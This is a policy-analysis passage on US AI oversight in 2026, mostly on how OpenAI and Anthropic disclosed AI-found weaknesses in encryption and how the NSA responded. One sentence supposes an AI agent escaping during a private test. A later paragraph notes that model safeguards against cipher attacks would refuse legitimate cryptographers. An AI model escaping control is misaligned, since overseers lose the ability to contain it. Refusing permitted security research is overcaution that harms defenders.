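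The administration's main reason for keeping the system voluntary is competition. Trump told Clayton's task force to address AI's security risks while keeping America competitive, and he had postponed the order on testing models for the same reason. The accord's signatories gave another reason, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", though they said it might make sense to turn their promises into law later. Defenders could also argue that agents are changing so quickly that a detailed rule written in 2026 might soon require the wrong precautions.

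In August, five Democratic senators used competition as an argument for legislation. They asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make tests of frontier models permanent, and argued that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" made American models look less predictable to customers than Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also objected to the government's inconsistent approach to safety reviews, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police their own industry under federal supervision. Such a body could make the ten practices a condition of membership and punish members who hid an incident, though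 the largest developers would probably have a lot of influence over it.

Congress is considering narrower measures as well. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. In November, House Republicans introduced a bill to create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board would investigate the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent more, but it could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face liability because of its findings. That protection might persuade a developer's engineers to speak openly. However, the board would have to hear about an incident before it could vote to investigate, and if an agent escaped during a private test, the board might hear about it only if the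 developer chose to report it.

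## The encryption findings of late 2026

During 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The two companies told the US government privately, and the public learned of the weaknesses in December. Unlike the summer's reports about AI agents, this notice concerned a discovery not known to have harmed anyone.

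### What the encryption protects

When someone logs in to a bank, the browser and the bank's server have to agree on a secret key over a line that strangers can read. Public-key encryption makes this possible. Digital signatures, which use similar mathematics, prove that the server belongs to the bank or that a software update comes from its maker. In the RSA system, the server publishes the product of two large primes, and anyone who could work out the primes could read its messages. Multiplying the primes takes an instant, but recovering them from a 617-digit product, the size used in RSA-2048, would take ordinary computers far too long by any published method. People trust RSA because mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades and failed, though nobody has proved that none exists. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and the other older public-key systems (Patton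 and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*). Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on different problems, which experts believe are hard even for a quantum computer. The leading replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. They need more data than the systems they replace. Agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes in one version, compared with 64 in a modern system of the older kind.

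### From private reports to a public warning

The private talks began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The starting date, CAISI's involvement, Google's role and the companies' belief that they could plausibly break encryption all come from VandeHei's unnamed sources. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed only that they found weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them promptly.

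More outlets reported that the NSA then asked for a pause, though neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed it. An AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), says that the New York Times also reported the request and that the NSA did not immediately respond to questions about it. Accounts of the Financial Times' reporting differ on what the agency wanted. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) describes a request to pause the research or limit it to small teams. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to work only through tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the NSA, which would have let the research continue while the agency monitored it.

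VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company paused. OpenAI reportedly told its researchers to stop work that might break encryption and moved it into restricted groups, but this comes from *هشدار NSA به اوپنایآی و آنتروپیک درباره تحقیقات رمزنگاری با هوش مصنوعی*, a summary of Western reports by the Iranian state broadcaster IRIB News. In December the two companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this as a sign that the tests were continuing. The companies' statement reads like a polite objection to a pause, but it doesn't show whether either had agreed to one.

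Anthropic also sent draft papers on lattices to outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. Rumours spread that AI had broken RSA-2048, and on 26 November the journal *Nature* asked in a headline whether AI had cracked internet encryption. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November.

The NSA issued its warning two days later, sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. It said leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. It did not name the companies or the systems. The warning was for owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which handle intelligence, military command and classified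 data, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

A more practical advisory, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*, came out the same week. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes its six steps. An organisation first lists everywhere it uses cryptography, from Wi-Fi to software signatures. It has to replace its digital certificates, re-sign its software, and isolate and monitor anything it can't upgrade. The NSA also wants web servers to use TLS 1.3, a newer version of the protocol that secures web connections, because methods that combine old and new encryption work only with that version.

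Much of this was already government policy, but the findings gave organisations a reason to hurry. President Trump had ordered a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in June with Executive Order 14412. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, new commercial products for national security systems had to support it from 2027, and agencies were to phase out by 2030 any older systems that couldn't.

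Eight technology companies backed the government that evening: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible but didn't mention any AI discovery. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was more direct, saying, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in their own statement that they had found the weaknesses.

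### Two separate discoveries

OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they had reported to the government did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that Anthropic had found a method quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption. Both are right because they refer to different discoveries. The companies said that the weaknesses they had reported were "unrelated" to Anthropic's lattice papers.

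| | Findings reported to the government | Anthropic's lattice papers |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Anthropic |
| What they bear on | Some cryptography in use today | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards |
| Practical danger | No immediate threat, according to the companies | None at the key sizes in use |
| Published | No | Yes, with full proofs |
| Outside check | Officials only, as far as is known | Independent cryptographers |

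Little is public about the first set. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so correcting a programming error won't remove them. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid", HeadTopics reports. Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which systems are affected, how much easier an attack becomes, or whether it needs a quantum computer. Sabah's sources say RSA-2048 is not at urgent risk. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve system, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. That might mean P-256 is affected, but a quantum computer would break it anyway, so Google and Mozilla had another reason to replace it.

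The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. This rules out a sudden collapse of online security, but not an attack that takes years to develop or one that a rich state could afford to use against a few valuable targets. On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat".

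For the lattice result, Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm that is "asymptotically" faster than earlier ones, which means that it is faster once the keys are large enough. Suppose one method takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and another takes a million times n. The second is asymptotically faster, but it is slower for every problem smaller than a million. At the key sizes people use, Anthropic's method is far slower than existing attacks. According to the reviewers' estimate in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), it would need a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

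Anthropic still said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on. The reviewers, a new panel of 21 researchers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, expected others to improve the attack soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. They advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards anyway, since a much smaller quantum computer could break the old systems. They also recommended hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

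### What the companies undertook

In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic listed measures they had taken or were taking:

- They have restricted access to the findings.
- They have tightened security around their most capable models.
- They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.
- They are strengthening the safeguards on the models they sell and the ones they use themselves, so that these don't help anyone find new ways to break common encryption.
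- They are bringing forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, and will finish the critical systems earlier.

Only the migration has a deadline. Outsiders will be able to check part of it, because anyone who connects to a public web server can see which key exchange methods it accepts. Outsiders can't see inside the companies' networks, where the findings are.

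The new safeguards could also hinder defenders. Cryptographers test a system by trying to break it, so a model that refuses to attack ciphers will refuse some of the people who make them safer. The review group wants more of this testing, and asked AI developers to share which systems they had tried to break, which they had been unable to break and how much effort they had spent. A list of the systems that were not broken would be reassuring, but if the companies published a nearly complete one, readers could work out from the omissions which systems had been broken.

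### Compared with reporting a software flaw

Researchers who privately report a software flaw often give its maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar, warning the government early and consulting it closely on "what to disclose and when". Users received instructions but no explanation of how an attack would work. The two companies also agreed on a public account, despite competing fiercely. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that "the labs disclosed responsibly, and the U.S. government moved fast".

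The comparison does not extend to repairs, because no single company can patch a weakness in mathematics that thousands of products use. Every bank, hospital and ministry has to find and replace the affected parts, some of which are built into hardware. Britain's timetable, set before these findings, gives large organisations until 2035 to finish, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The companies may therefore have to keep their methods secret for years.

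Keeping the findings secret will be difficult, because a foreign intelligence service would want them. VandeHei says that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. According to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, a RAND security level that is not meant to stop state spies. No official body awards these levels. Limits on outgoing data would do little to prevent a leak, because the central idea of an attack might fit on a few pages, and an employee could memorise it or say it aloud in a meeting.

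The FBI has charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room where staff discussed research and dealings with the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The charge is unproven, and Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, did not say that a foreign state was involved. But the case shows why the companies have to protect conversations as well as stored files.

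The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* argues that a stolen mathematical breakthrough is more dangerous than a stolen bomb design because it can be used almost immediately. This argument is overstated if an attack needs a great deal of computing power, as VandeHei's account suggests, but a thief would still save the time and money the companies spent finding the weakness.

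The NSA also had mixed interests, because a secret weakness in widely used encryption is valuable for spying on foreign communications. If the companies did the research only in teams that coordinated with the NSA, the agency would learn about each new weakness long before most of the people who relied on the encryption. There is no public evidence that the NSA exploited these findings, and it reduced their value for spying by urging a faster migration. But the companies didn't say who could have overruled the agency if it had wanted to wait longer.

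### Whether the secrecy helped

If VandeHei is right that the companies reported the findings in the summer, the public waited between two and six months for a warning. During that time, foreign agencies could go on recording encrypted traffic to read later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says adversaries already do this. A hospital that sent patient records over an older connection in September can upgrade its servers now, but that won't protect any copies already made. Reiner said stolen data was "on an even tighter clock than before".

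Defenders of the delay can answer that a few months hardly matter in a migration that takes years, and that the government had already told everyone to start. Many connections were also safe from harvesting. According to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*, Cloudflare said 73 per cent of the human traffic reaching its network already had post-quantum encryption, up from just over 35 per cent in 2025. Officials also needed time to check the findings and write useful instructions. A vague alarm in August might have caused panic and hinted to attackers where to look.

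The NSA's own advice weakens the first of these arguments. The NSA says that administrators can often reduce the risk immediately by changing the settings on TLS servers, without a major redesign. An administrator who had known in September that the matter was urgent could have made these changes within weeks. The hint to attackers was also unavoidable, because any public warning would reveal that a weakness existed, as December's did.

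Secrecy didn't prevent panic either. Anthropic kept its lattice papers among a small group for only two weeks, but by the end of that time many people believed that AI had broken the encryption protecting their bank accounts. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public. Anthropic could have said earlier, without releasing the proofs, that the papers threatened no system in use.

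Eurasia Review suggests short, dated statements that separate what is known from what has to stay confidential, and tell people what to do. The government could have kept the methods behind the secret findings private and still told every organisation in the autumn to change its server settings at once. The large technology companies had been briefed by 2 December, though Sabah says they asked the government for more detail. Regional hospitals and small software firms had to wait for the announcement, which didn't tell them which of their systems to replace first.
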